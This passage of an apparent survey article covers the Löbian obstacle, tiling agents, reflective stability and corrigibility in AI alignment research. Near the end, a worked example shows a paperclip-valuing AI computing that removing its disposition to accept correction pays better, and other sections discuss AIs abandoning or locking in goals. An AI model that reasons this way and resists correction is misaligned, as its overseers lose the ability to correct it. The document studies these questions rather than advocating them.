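| Sixth | T₀, or ZFC | None by this argument | 0 |

The sixth agent can still perform other acts that ZFC proves to be good enough, but it can't use this argument to approve even a trivial correction to its own code. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the chain would still end. Combining the axioms of all the numbered systems doesn't help either, because an agent using the combined system would have to give its successor some particular Tₙ, leaving only n rewrites.

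Each theory in the chain is also weaker than the one before it. For instance, T₅ proves that T₄ is consistent, but T₄ does not prove this. An agent that rewrites itself to become more intelligent must therefore give up some of its ability to prove things with each rewrite.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to argue that the obstacle is more than a quirk of formal proof, and that an agent should not simply assume its successor reasons correctly. In the paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged.

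Suppose the agent trusts its later self completely. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that waiting is safe, so it waits. A moment later it is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

When pressing the button is the fallback, an agent that uses ZFC does better. It tries to prove that waiting is at least as good, but fails because it cannot prove that its later self's proofs are sound, so it presses the button. The same limit that keeps it from approving harmless rewrites therefore keeps it from waiting forever. Any way around the Löbian obstacle must give the agent enough trust to rewrite itself without also letting it wait forever.

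The post *escaping the loebian obstacle* doubts that the obstacle is a real problem. It suggests that an agent can believe its formal system corresponds to the world without adding this belief to its axioms. A commenter objected that the same proofs go through whether or not the agent has this belief, and asked how the belief would affect anything else. The belief would help only if it changed the condition under which the agent acts, but then the agent could also use it to justify waiting.

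### Chains that do not end

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and the power of their systems never falls below a level the designer fixes at the start.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call one of these constructions parametric polymorphism. The agents share a system that contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The system proves that whatever it proves about κ is true of κ − 1, as long as κ is above zero. It does not prove that its theorems are true of κ itself. Suppose each agent requires a proof that the world will stay safe for κ steps. The builder knows that its successor, one step from now, will act only on such a proof, so it can infer that the world will then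 be safe for κ − 1 steps. Including the first step, this makes κ steps, so the builder can approve a successor that uses the same system. However, the agents must restate their goals in terms of κ, whose value none of them knows.

Fallenstein and Soares find a different result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true statements, in which each system proves that any statement of a certain kind that the next one proves is true. The numbering goes up rather than down, so an agent can justify rewriting itself indefinitely. But the guarantee covers only statements of the form "for every number n, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check each instance, for example "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps".

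If a statement of this kind is false, some finite stretch of history will refute it, whereas no finite wait can refute the claim that someone will eventually press the button. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can put comparisons of expected utility in the required form if it discounts later rewards and can compute the relevant quantities. Discounting gives the agent a reason to press the button sooner, because a later press is worth less.

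Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, says that agents "tile" when they license the construction of similar successors without running into the problems of self-reference that Gödel's and Löb's theorems describe. He reports that the earlier results apply when the agent can prove some basic properties of its environment. He then shows that causal graphs (diagrams of which variables affect which others) with a particular structure satisfy that requirement.

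*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes a more cautious remedy, in which the builder lets the second agent reason but not act. The builder then has to endorse only the second agent's judgment that a certain act is permissible, and the paper gives a separate method for that. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the builder does not really delegate anything, since it must still perform every act itself.

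*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report from a later workshop, concluded that the existing solutions handled both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory". Because these solutions solved the standard examples, their flaws had become harder to see.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Another approach replaces proof with probability. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent system of the relevant kind can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct a sentence that means "this sentence is not true." In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász (2013) asked whether a system could describe its own probabilities instead. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),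 calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Christiano and his colleagues look for a way of assigning a probability P(φ) to every sentence, including sentences about P. They call P coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and respects the logical relations between sentences. They also require a reflection principle, which says that for all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

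Such a reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly, and this gap avoids the paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were less than 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were more than 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. So P(G) is exactly 0.5, and the reasoner cannot tell whether it is 0.5 or very slightly less.

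Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out that nobody could therefore compute P. The approach also did not remove the danger of trusting too much. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an agent based on it falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as a proof-based agent.

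### The self-trust of logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a logical inductor, a process that a computer can carry out given enough time. It assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical statements and revises them as it computes for longer and receives more proofs. It behaves like a market in bets on those statements. Roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

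Garrabrant and colleagues use "self-trust" for several relations between an inductor's present and future beliefs. One of them is that its current expectations approximately match what it expects its later expectations to be. If it thinks it is equally likely to assign a conjecture a probability of 0.9 or 0.3 later, it should assign about 0.6 today. This resembles van Fraassen's principle, on which Arntzenius modelled Desire Reflection, but the inductor gains knowledge by calculating as well as by observing.

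*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that inductors do not, and should not, satisfy a stronger, natural requirement of deference to their later selves. The requirement is that, conditional on its later probability for φ being at least p, an inductor's present probability for φ is also at least about p. The paper compares this to the deductive principle "if I prove φ, it is true". An inductor should not defer in this way when φ is the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5", because if it learned that its later probability would be 0.5 or more, it would know that φ is false.

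Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version in which the inductor has only imprecise access to its later probability. The supposition takes effect gradually as the later probability rises above p, instead of switching on exactly at p. An inductor that supposes its later self will be confident of φ is then at least about that confident now. For the troublesome sentence, its later probability will be very close to 0.5, and it cannot predict whether that probability will be above or below 0.5.

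Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the inductor never proves that its later conclusions are true. But the guarantee is weaker as a result, holding only approximately and in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its later probabilities may still want to change how its later self chooses. *seeking collaborators* mentions one limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, which its author hopes to improve on considerably.

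### Tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) distinguish two problems for an agent that builds successors. In the tiling problem, the agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. In a harder version, which they call "reflective stability of goal systems under self-improvement", the successor must also be more intelligent than its builder.

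In later work, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport define trust in terms of an agent's preferences. An agent's earlier self trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the later self. This trust does not require the earlier self to have proved that the later self's conclusions are true. A set of properties tiles if earlier selves trust later ones with respect to changes that could violate those properties. Demski and colleagues describe dynamic consistency and reflective consistency as forerunners of tiling.

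They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their theorem for an updateless agent that optimises its whole policy avoids the obstacle, but they find it unsatisfying. Such an agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choice it cannot predict.

They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, which chooses a response only to the current observation. This agent has to estimate what it will do elsewhere, and it can get stuck. Suppose that it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased and a message telling it which attempt it is on. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If q is its probability that its other self presses red, then:

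- Pressing red is worth 5 × q.
- Pressing green is worth 10 × (1 − q).

If q is above two thirds, the agent presses red, although pressing green both times would yield twice as much. It would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues assume there are no such traps and prove that UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their most detailed theorem, a modification can only fix the agent's response to one other observation, and it can't trigger further modifications. They assume that fixing a response is worth no more than giving the same response without modification. The agent knows that its later self will choose whatever UDT 1.0 ranks highest, and it expects that choice to be at least as good as any response it could impose, so it gains nothing by imposing one. It doesn't need to know which response its later self will choose, so the result satisfies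 the requirement of Vingean reflection.

The proof depends heavily on the agent's confidence in that choice. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax" and admit that it is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also relies on an agent whose probabilities can refer to themselves. Demski and colleagues think the framework of Christiano and his colleagues could make this rigorous but not practical.

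*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken this assumption by letting the agent's estimate of how well its later self will choose fall short of the true best value, as long as the average shortfall vanishes as the agent learns. The paper also aims to replace the requirement that the agent know every logical consequence of its beliefs with a single condition on a logical inductor, and calls the result "reflectively stable". Because the shortfall only has to vanish on average, an agent could still have reason to modify itself at some points.

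## Endorsing one's own way of deciding versus trusting a successor's reasoning

An agent may refuse to build a successor like itself for two reasons, either of which can apply without the other. It may expect better results from a successor that decides differently, or it may be unable to establish that the successor's conclusions are true. Meacham's test and Yudkowsky's 2010 test check for the first problem, while the Löbian obstacle is an instance of the second.

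### A successor that the builder cannot vouch for

Suppose an AI aims to maximize expected utility, but works alone unless it can prove, in its formal system T, that an alternative is at least as good. Working alone is worth 60. The AI could instead build a successor with the same goals, decision rule and formal system, but a much faster computer. This successor would find plans worth 100.

The AI has no objection to the successor's goals or rule. If someone showed it one of the successor's plans with the proof, it would check the proof and carry out the plan itself. But it must decide whether to build the successor before any such plan exists. Because of Löb's theorem, it cannot prove in advance that any plan the successor proves good enough really is worth at least 60. It therefore works alone and gets 60.

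A small change to the case shows that the builder lacks only trust in its successor's reasoning. If the builder reasons in a stronger system, T₁, which adds to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true, and the successor keeps T, then the builder can vouch for the successor's plans. It builds the successor and gets 100, with the same goals and the same rule for choosing as before.

The AI's demand for proof is arguably part of how it decides, and an onlooker who assumes that T proves only truths can see that a more trusting rule would have earned it 100. The AI cannot prove this, because the proof would need the same step from "T proves this" to "this is true". By its own standard it has no reason to wish for another rule, so it passes Yudkowsky's 2010 test. It fails Arbital's test for reflective consistency, which requires it to approve of a like-minded successor. Approval in that sense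 takes both endorsement and trust, so failing the test doesn't show which of them is missing.

### A successor that the builder trusts but does not want

Suppose a causal AI must build a successor to play Newcomb's game for it. At nine o'clock it chooses between two designs, and at noon the Predictor, which is 99% accurate, will examine the successor's code. One design follows CDT, and the other follows the patched rule, which differs from CDT only in taking just box B. The builder reasons in a system strong enough to prove that everything the CDT successor proves is true.

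The CDT successor will prove that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, whatever box B holds, and the builder accepts the proof. But the builder still builds the patched successor, because it expects $990,000 from that design and $11,000 from the CDT successor, since the Predictor will probably fill box B only for the patched design. The builder doesn't need to trust the patched successor's reasoning here, because it can read in the code that the successor will take one box.

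If the Predictor had instead examined the builder's code and filled the boxes the day before, the builder would prefer the CDT successor by $1,000, but its trust in the successor's calculations would not change.

Such a builder and its successor differ in what Soares and Fallenstein call the "optimization target", which is an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. In their example, a CDT agent that is about to be copied expects its later self to choose correctly by the later self's target. But that target will treat the copy's choice as fixed, while the agent can still influence the copy by rewriting itself before the copying. More reliable proofs would not remove the conflict, because neither self has miscalculated.

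### The two properties compared

The five questions from the opening section receive different answers for each property:

| Question | Endorsing a way of deciding | Trusting a successor's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent judge? | A rule, by what its users would receive | Conclusions, by whether they are true |
| By whose standard? | Its own way of ranking prospects | Its own formal system or, in probabilistic versions, its own credences |
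| At what time? | The answer can change once a prediction has been made | In the proof-based case, the answer changes only if a formal system does |
| Against which alternatives? | Rival rules | None |
| Is permission enough? | Definitions differ | Trust permits reliance and ranks nothing |

An agent can trust another agent's reasoning without sharing its values. A paperclip maximizer can accept a theorem that a staple maximizer has proved, though it would not want to build a staple maximizer. Trust alone also doesn't determine which successor to choose, since the causal builder could trust a dozen designs and would still need its own decision rule to rank them. But the proof-based AI must be able to trust the successor's reasoning before it can act on the difference between 100 and 60.

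### Why both are called "reflective"

Both properties concern an agent that reasons about itself, but the word "reflection" comes from two traditions. Logicians use "reflection principle" for the claim that whatever a given system proves is true. The proof-based AI cannot establish this claim about T. When Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection", they mean that an agent who considers its own rule may want to replace it.

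Arbital's *Vingean reflection* treats trusting a successor's reasoning and endorsing one's own way of deciding as one subject. It begins with the problem of trust, which is that a designer must approve an agent without knowing exactly what it will do. Even a chess program considering whether to think for another minute faces a version of this problem, because it must expect its further thoughts to aim at winning without knowing what they will be. The entry then describes the subject as the study of how an agent wants thinking to occur, which is the basis of its definition of reflective stability. It names tiling agents theory as the main line of research on both.

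Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also starts from agents that will "approve the construction of highly similar agents". The proof-based AI and the causal AI both fail this condition, for unrelated reasons.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list decision theory and Vingean reflection as separate problems, but write that the impact of a system that becomes superintelligent by modifying itself "depends entirely upon the correctness" of its reasoning about the modifications. This is true only if "correctness" covers the agent's decision theory as well as the truth of its conclusions. In their Retro Blackmail case, a CDT machine correctly predicts what rewriting itself would cause, but still leaves itself open to the blackmailer.

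The two properties are worth studying together because designers who want an AI to improve itself many times while keeping its original design need both. If the AI does not trust its successor's reasoning, it may never make the first improvement, and if it does not endorse its own way of deciding, it may change itself to a different design.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real agents

Benja Fallenstein describes the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 MIRI interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She says that no sufficiently strong formal system can "know that everything that it proves to be true ...". She calls an agent that acts only on proofs a toy model and expects any practical AI to reason with probabilities.

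In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the work on self-referring probabilities, describes the problem as building an agent that accepts changes to its own design and "with very high probability continues to pursue the same goal" afterwards. He agrees that an agent cannot formally trust its own reasoning, but is not convinced that this makes self-improvement an especially important safety problem.

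Fallenstein's definition describes a limit on formal systems, while Christiano's describes an aim that allows for a small chance of failure. The two are compatible, because an AI could be subject to the limit and still achieve the aim. They differ on how much confidence an AI needs before it rewrites itself, and on how it could get that confidence.

Christiano's main argument has three steps:

1. Suppose an agent shares our values and estimates every quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do.
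2. The expected value of an outcome in which a certain successor exists is one more quantity of this kind.
3. The agent will therefore not predictably overestimate or underestimate the successor, and will give its existence the right weight.

An agent like this would have no special difficulty with the first case. If it thinks the successor will achieve 100 when its reasoning is sound and 0 otherwise, it should build the successor as long as it is more than 60% confident in that reasoning. The threshold rises as failure gets worse. If a faulty successor would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of achieving 0, the agent should build it only if it is more than about 99.6% confident.

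In the second case, a causal AI would still prefer the patched successor even if its estimates were perfectly calibrated. Probabilistic confidence can replace proof as a basis for trusting a successor's reasoning, but it does not lead an agent to endorse its own decision rule.

### How much confidence is enough

Fallenstein's case for proof depends on how many times an AI might rewrite itself. She imagines one that does so billions of times and must still have its original goals at the end. She says a risk below one in 100 billion for each rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Machine-checked proof is the only way she knows of to become that confident.

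Christiano thinks "billions" is misleading and that "tens" would be closer, even in the most extreme case. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than thirteen times as efficient, and by then it would have superseded its designers' earlier work. With ten independent steps, a risk of failure of about one in 1,000 at each would be enough for a 99% chance of overall success. With a billion steps, the risk at each would have to be 100 million times smaller to give the same chance.

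The risks at different steps also need not be independent. Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein about Jacob Steinhardt's suggestion to use martingales, a statistical tool that can bound the chance of failure over very long periods by making failures at different steps coincide. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still require extreme confidence. Christiano similarly notes that related changes tend to fail together, so a change made up of many small parts won't necessarily fail.

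They also disagree about testing. Fallenstein argues that experiments cannot settle whether an early rewrite will have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system, because nobody can simulate those conditions in advance. Christiano replies that the dangerous errors are unusual in that they would have to leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it pursues, and then stay hidden. Earlier versions of a system could watch their successors, and a version only slightly less capable could supervise closely.

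This answers part of Fallenstein's worry, since nobody would have to predict the distant future in one step. But each supervisor must be reliable and able to recognise faults that may appear only in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Christiano's case is strongest if improvements come in a few moderate steps that earlier systems can inspect.

### Whether probability removes the obstacle

Fallenstein gives a second reason the obstacle might matter to a probabilistic AI. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, which includes Tarski's theorem about truth and Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will run forever. Similar arguments affect simple forms of probabilistic reasoning, so she thought the difficulty was unlikely to vanish by itself. In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein report that many of these obstacles carry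 over to early probabilistic logics.

This evidence concerns particular logics. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, and logical inductors achieve approximate self-trust, so the whole obstacle need not carry over to other systems. But avoiding Löb's theorem does not by itself provide a working theory of trust. When Christiano and his colleagues announced their probabilistic system, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledged that they had not yet worked out whether it solved the problem for self-modification.

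Christiano suggests treating one's own judgments like those of wise peers, as evidence, which new considerations can overturn. For example, a person who learns that she gives a probability of 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50%" can change her mind and believe it. He adds that people have no axiom that their own reasoning is sound, and that they trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have observed how reliable they are.

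Fallenstein doubts that human experience is a good guide, because people have never redesigned their own brains. Someone may give up environmentalism, but nobody becomes a "triangularist" who thinks it a moral duty to make every tool triangular. Changes to an AI's basic design could produce values that strange. She expects that a person who tried to make a long series of deep changes to her own mind would probably lose her values, or else succeed by having a computer check formal proofs.

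Her proposal is narrower than the toy model suggests. An AI would prove how its code behaves on ideal hardware, then use probabilities to allow for physical faults, such as a cosmic ray striking a transistor. It might prove only that its image-processing algorithm finishes within a certain number of steps, since it could recover from that algorithm's mistakes. She would not accept rules of thumb in the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly. She answered that designers could build an AI whose intuitions about code are easier than ours to turn into proofs.

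### A gap in the theory, and who should fill it

Soares and Fallenstein ask how agents can gain "very high confidence in agents that use similar reasoning systems" without running into paradoxes of self-reference. They compare a military drone, which engineers could verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that must run a whole war and will devise strategies nobody foresaw. Their argument does not depend on real AIs using formal logic, but they thought logic was a good place to start because people already use formal methods where they need great reliability, as in autopilot software.

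In a footnote, they concede much of Christiano's central point, agreeing that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows) would also reason well about its successors. They still want to check this case separately, because human reasoning is fallible and much depends on the result. Christiano agrees that nobody yet understands reasoning under logical uncertainty in general, and that self-modification might be a productive test problem for it.

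Christiano disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein about whether people need to solve this problem in advance. He expects researchers to solve it on the way to human-level AI, and thinks that if they don't, they could safely leave it to an AI of that level. Soares and Fallenstein consider it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is. An AI designed with a mistaken standard of valid reasoning might regard the correct standard as an error and build only successors that share its mistake.

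Christiano replies that an effective reasoner will provisionally accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions, so it would recover a useful pattern that its designers had left out. The proof-based AI in the first case could not do this, because even a long record of success by a successor is not a proof in T. His reply therefore works only for AIs that accept such evidence when they judge a rewrite. Fallenstein wanted a stricter standard for judging rewrites, because a mistake there could change every later version of the system.

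## Reflective stability of an AI's values in later alignment writing

Fallenstein feared that an AI would lose its goals over a long series of rewrites. Later alignment writers often call the property that would prevent this "reflective stability". They apply the term to an AI's values, or to its alignment as a whole, more often than to its decision rule.

In the comments on *The alignment stability problem*, a forum post by the researcher Seth Herd, a commenter pointed Herd to reflective stability, reflective consistency and tiling, adding that the page on reflective stability had little content. Herd adopted the term "reflective stability" anyway. He set tiling aside because it concerns formal proofs about successors, which he thought irrelevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI) built from neural networks.

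Arbital's definition concerns which successors an agent would build. Later writers use the same term for at least four other conditions.

### Four uses of the term

**The AI never modifies itself.** *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, a short forum post, claims that an AGI running the best possible source code "will not self-modify". This would help designers because anything they had proved about the code would stay true. Suppose they prove that a search through possible programs cannot find a malicious one that takes over the system, but the proof assumes that the search runs for exactly 100 steps. If more steps give better results, an AI that modifies itself may raise the limit, and the proof would no longer apply.

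The post makes an exception for worlds where a powerful agent punishes programs that do not rewrite themselves. A commenter added that a poor design might also survive, because an AI using it could wrongly conclude that the design is the best.

**The AI would keep a property if it had the choice.** In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen and colleagues call a property of an AI reflectively stable if the AI preserves it "when given the choice to modify itself". This is the closest of the four to Arbital's definition. Their definition applies even to an AI that cannot edit itself, since one can ask what it would do if it could. It also allows an AI to rewrite itself constantly, as long as the property survives.

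**The AI's values survive further thinking.** Lucassen had earlier described "reflective alignment" as alignment that "aims to be preserved even under value-reflection by the AI". A statement put to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, *Partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection*, also uses "reflection" in this sense. An AI may fail this condition without choosing to change its values, because it can be persuaded by an argument. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that an AI that can reflect on how it acquired its goals might have reason not to endorse them if people had controlled it by overly coercive means.

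Stuart Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes a condition in which the AI's values are the end point of reflection. His main example is reflective equilibrium, in which someone revises her moral judgments and principles until they fit together. She stops "when your morality is perfectly self-consistent", so she judges whether she has finished by the morality she has reached and no longer by her original intuitions. Armstrong writes that if the process goes wrong, it yields something "self-referentially stable, but not nice".

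Armstrong thinks errors tend to make such a process stop too early. For example, someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom can make the task easy by dropping one of the two, and the missing value is unlikely to return. A commenter wondered whether any set of values could be both nice and stable in this way, and suggested learning to live with some inconsistency.

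Consider four AIs that all start out valuing both cultures and freedom:

| The AI | Never modifies itself? | Would refuse to delete a value now? | Do its starting values survive thinking? | Does its thinking end in stable values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its code for speed, and no argument would move it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cannot edit itself, but would delete one value and then be content | Yes | No | No | Yes |
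| Leaves its code alone, but one argument would make it drop a value for good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaves its code alone, but changes its mind with every new argument | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last column does not depend on which values the AI ends up with. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the related point that an AI that prefers to change itself need not prefer changes that people would like, just as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent does not necessarily become kinder.

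Values that would not survive reflection can also last if nobody reflects on them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any fixed set of values for millions of years. Such an institution could restart its AIs from their original state, have earlier versions supervise later ones, or put hard questions to many copies and take a majority vote. It could even halt progress in philosophy and so keep values that would prove incoherent if anyone examined them.

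An AI's values may also change as it learns. One respondent to the forum statement objected that AIs working throughout the economy would meet many situations in which moral principles give way to profit. Those experiences might shape their values, and earlier reflection might not prepare them for this. Finnveden and colleagues share part of this worry. If an AI stores its values as a mixture of heuristics and habits of thought, as people seem to, then learning new facts may occasionally shift those values.

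It isn't always clear what counts as a change in an AI's goals. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd imagines a language model trained to be helpful. The model concludes that "helpfulness" means following suggestions from earlier text, and that this requires no humans. From its own point of view, it has discovered what its goal was all along. Herd allows that people could debate whether this is a change of goal. A definition of reflective stability based on the stated goal would count this AI as stable, but one based on the behaviour its designers intended would not.

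### How ordinary problem-solving might unsettle alignment

Lucassen calls alignment "unreflective" if it does not aim to survive the AI's reflection on its values. Training a language model to be helpful and harmless makes it friendly more often and harder to provoke into bad behaviour, but doesn't establish where its values would settle after prolonged thought. Lucassen nevertheless considers unreflective alignment the more promising approach, because designers could not later correct values that survive all reflection, and so would have to get them exactly right.

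The danger he saw comes from a useful skill he calls stepping back, which means giving up on an approach and returning to the goal behind it. Suppose an AI is trying to speed up a website by rewriting a database query. It can waste time by stepping back too soon, to confirm that the query is the right thing to work on, or too late, after working on a query that was never the cause. Ideally, it would step back exactly when doing so would change its priorities. Lucassen and colleagues call such a change a counterfactual priority change (CPC).

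The argument that this skill threatens alignment has four steps:

1. An AI needs to step back at the right times to complete long tasks.
2. Almost every task exercises the skill, so the AI will learn it in a very general form.
3. The AI will therefore apply it to its higher goals too, including the goal of doing what people ask.
4. If its alignment is unreflective, examining that goal would change its priorities, which is exactly the condition under which it has learned to step back.

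The AI then examines the goal and abandons it. Lucassen and colleagues call this CPC-destabilization.

Lucassen acknowledged that all four steps must hold, and that humans are a counterexample to the third. People abandon a failing approach within seconds, but can spend years on a career without asking whether it serves their aims. A commenter replied that people usually step back after a failure, and that failures are rare in ordinary life plans but common in difficult research. An AI doing such research would often have reason to question its higher goals. One participant in the discussion proposed that developers train AIs to notice recent, low-level mistakes quickly, but treat fast questioning of high-level goals as a dangerous capability. Developers would then occasionally have to restart an agent that got stuck.

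The 2024 study tested whether language models step back when doing so would change their priorities, and whether their preferences are unstable. Both of these risk factors for CPC-destabilization increased with the models' scale and capability, but the study does not show that they have caused any model to abandon its alignment. Herd describes the study as testing whether models would move sensibly from subgoals to the goals behind them, and notes that it did not directly examine how they reason about their top-level goals. The models tested were from the GPT-4 era and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the levels and the trend may no longer hold.

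As of September 2025, Herd had found no other experiment that addressed the question directly. He thought newer models reasoned well enough for researchers to study it.

### Experiments on self-modification and changes of value

In a later experiment, described in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models change themselves, but only through their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model had tools to write and revise its own prompt, which began empty. It drafted a prompt, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov told the models to make themselves better in some runs and happier in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, making 54 in total.

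Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction:

| Model | When it declared that it had finished |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | In every run |
| GPT-4o | In 11% of runs, or one in nine |
| Grok-4 | When told to seek happiness or given no goal, but not when told to improve |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro fell between Claude and GPT-4o. Stroganov normally allowed at most 20 revisions in a run, but extended one GPT-4o run to 101. Even in that run, the prompts kept expressing honesty, clarity and curiosity, though the wording changed. GPT-4o thus kept professing the same values even though it was about as far as possible from an AI that never modifies itself.

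Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models also could not change their weights, the numbers set during training. A model with unchanged weights may keep writing the values that its developers trained into it, so the result provides little evidence about an AI that could edit its weights.

The decision to stop resembles Armstrong's end point because each model judged its revisions by its own standard. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three revisions, and its stated reason was that changing itself further without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". A model that stops has found nothing more to change by its own standard, but its prompt may still be bad.

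*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models would keep their values if given the choice. It takes pairs of outcomes that a model ranks and examines how the model regards futures in which it would reverse that ranking. Larger models were less willing to accept large reversals. The paper cautions that this does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. A model could state a preference for keeping its values without acting on it.

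None of these experiments follows a model through many rounds of real retraining. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that alignment can shift over a limited sequence of updates, and treats the effect of longer sequences as an open question.

### Whether an AI would remain open to correction

Designers often want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts their correction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks for goals that can adapt to new information but also stay stable when the AI improves itself. These two demands seem to conflict. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist having that goal changed, like Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill.

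Suppose an AI wants paperclips, but its training has also made it accept corrections. It expects to make 100 paperclips if its programmers leave it alone and 10 if they give it another goal, which it thinks is 50% likely. The values of its two options, measured in paperclips, are:

- Go on accepting corrections: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55
- Remove the disposition to accept them: 100

Suppose an AI wants paperclips and is also disposed to accept corrections. Accepting corrections does not advance its goal, so the AI has no reason based on that goal to protect the disposition, and it will remove it if it can edit itself safely. Its corrigibility is therefore reflectively unstable in Lucassen's sense, while its desire for paperclips is stable.

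The standard answer is to make deference the goal itself. Suppose another AI wants its programmers to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it has misunderstood them. If it acts on what they want, the result is worth 100 by its own standard, and if it acts on the misunderstanding, 20. A correction would clear up the misunderstanding. Its options are then worth:

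- Go on accepting corrections: 100
- Remove the disposition to accept them: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

An AI that wants to stay correctable has a reason to build successors that are correctable too, so its deference is stable for the same reason as a paperclip maximizer's goal of making paperclips.

Whether an AI would keep deferring to its programmers depends on exactly what its goal refers to. If it wants what they want today, it will treat any later change in their wishes as an error to resist. If it wants whatever they will want later, it may try to steer them toward wants that are easy to satisfy. Even an AI that would now choose to keep its deference might later reinterpret it. Herd gives the example of an AI concluding that harmlessness requires forcing people to be safe.

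Herd once hoped that an AI would naturally stabilise the goals it had been given. An AI with several open-ended goals has a reason to rank them, since they compete for its time, and to stop its later self from overwriting the important ones. He calls the result a "phase shift" into reflective stability, like a liquid turning solid. He now thinks this is unlikely to go well by default, because an AI that is about to lock in its goals has good reason to examine them first. He suggests it might go better if the AI's main goal were to follow instructions and people instructed it to work out how to keep that goal stable.

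*Corrigibility Transformation* instead starts by letting the agent refuse any update without losing anything. The agent then has no motive for sabotage, such as using resources to stop people from requesting updates or hiding behaviour that would prompt a correction. But it still needs a reason to want to accept an update.

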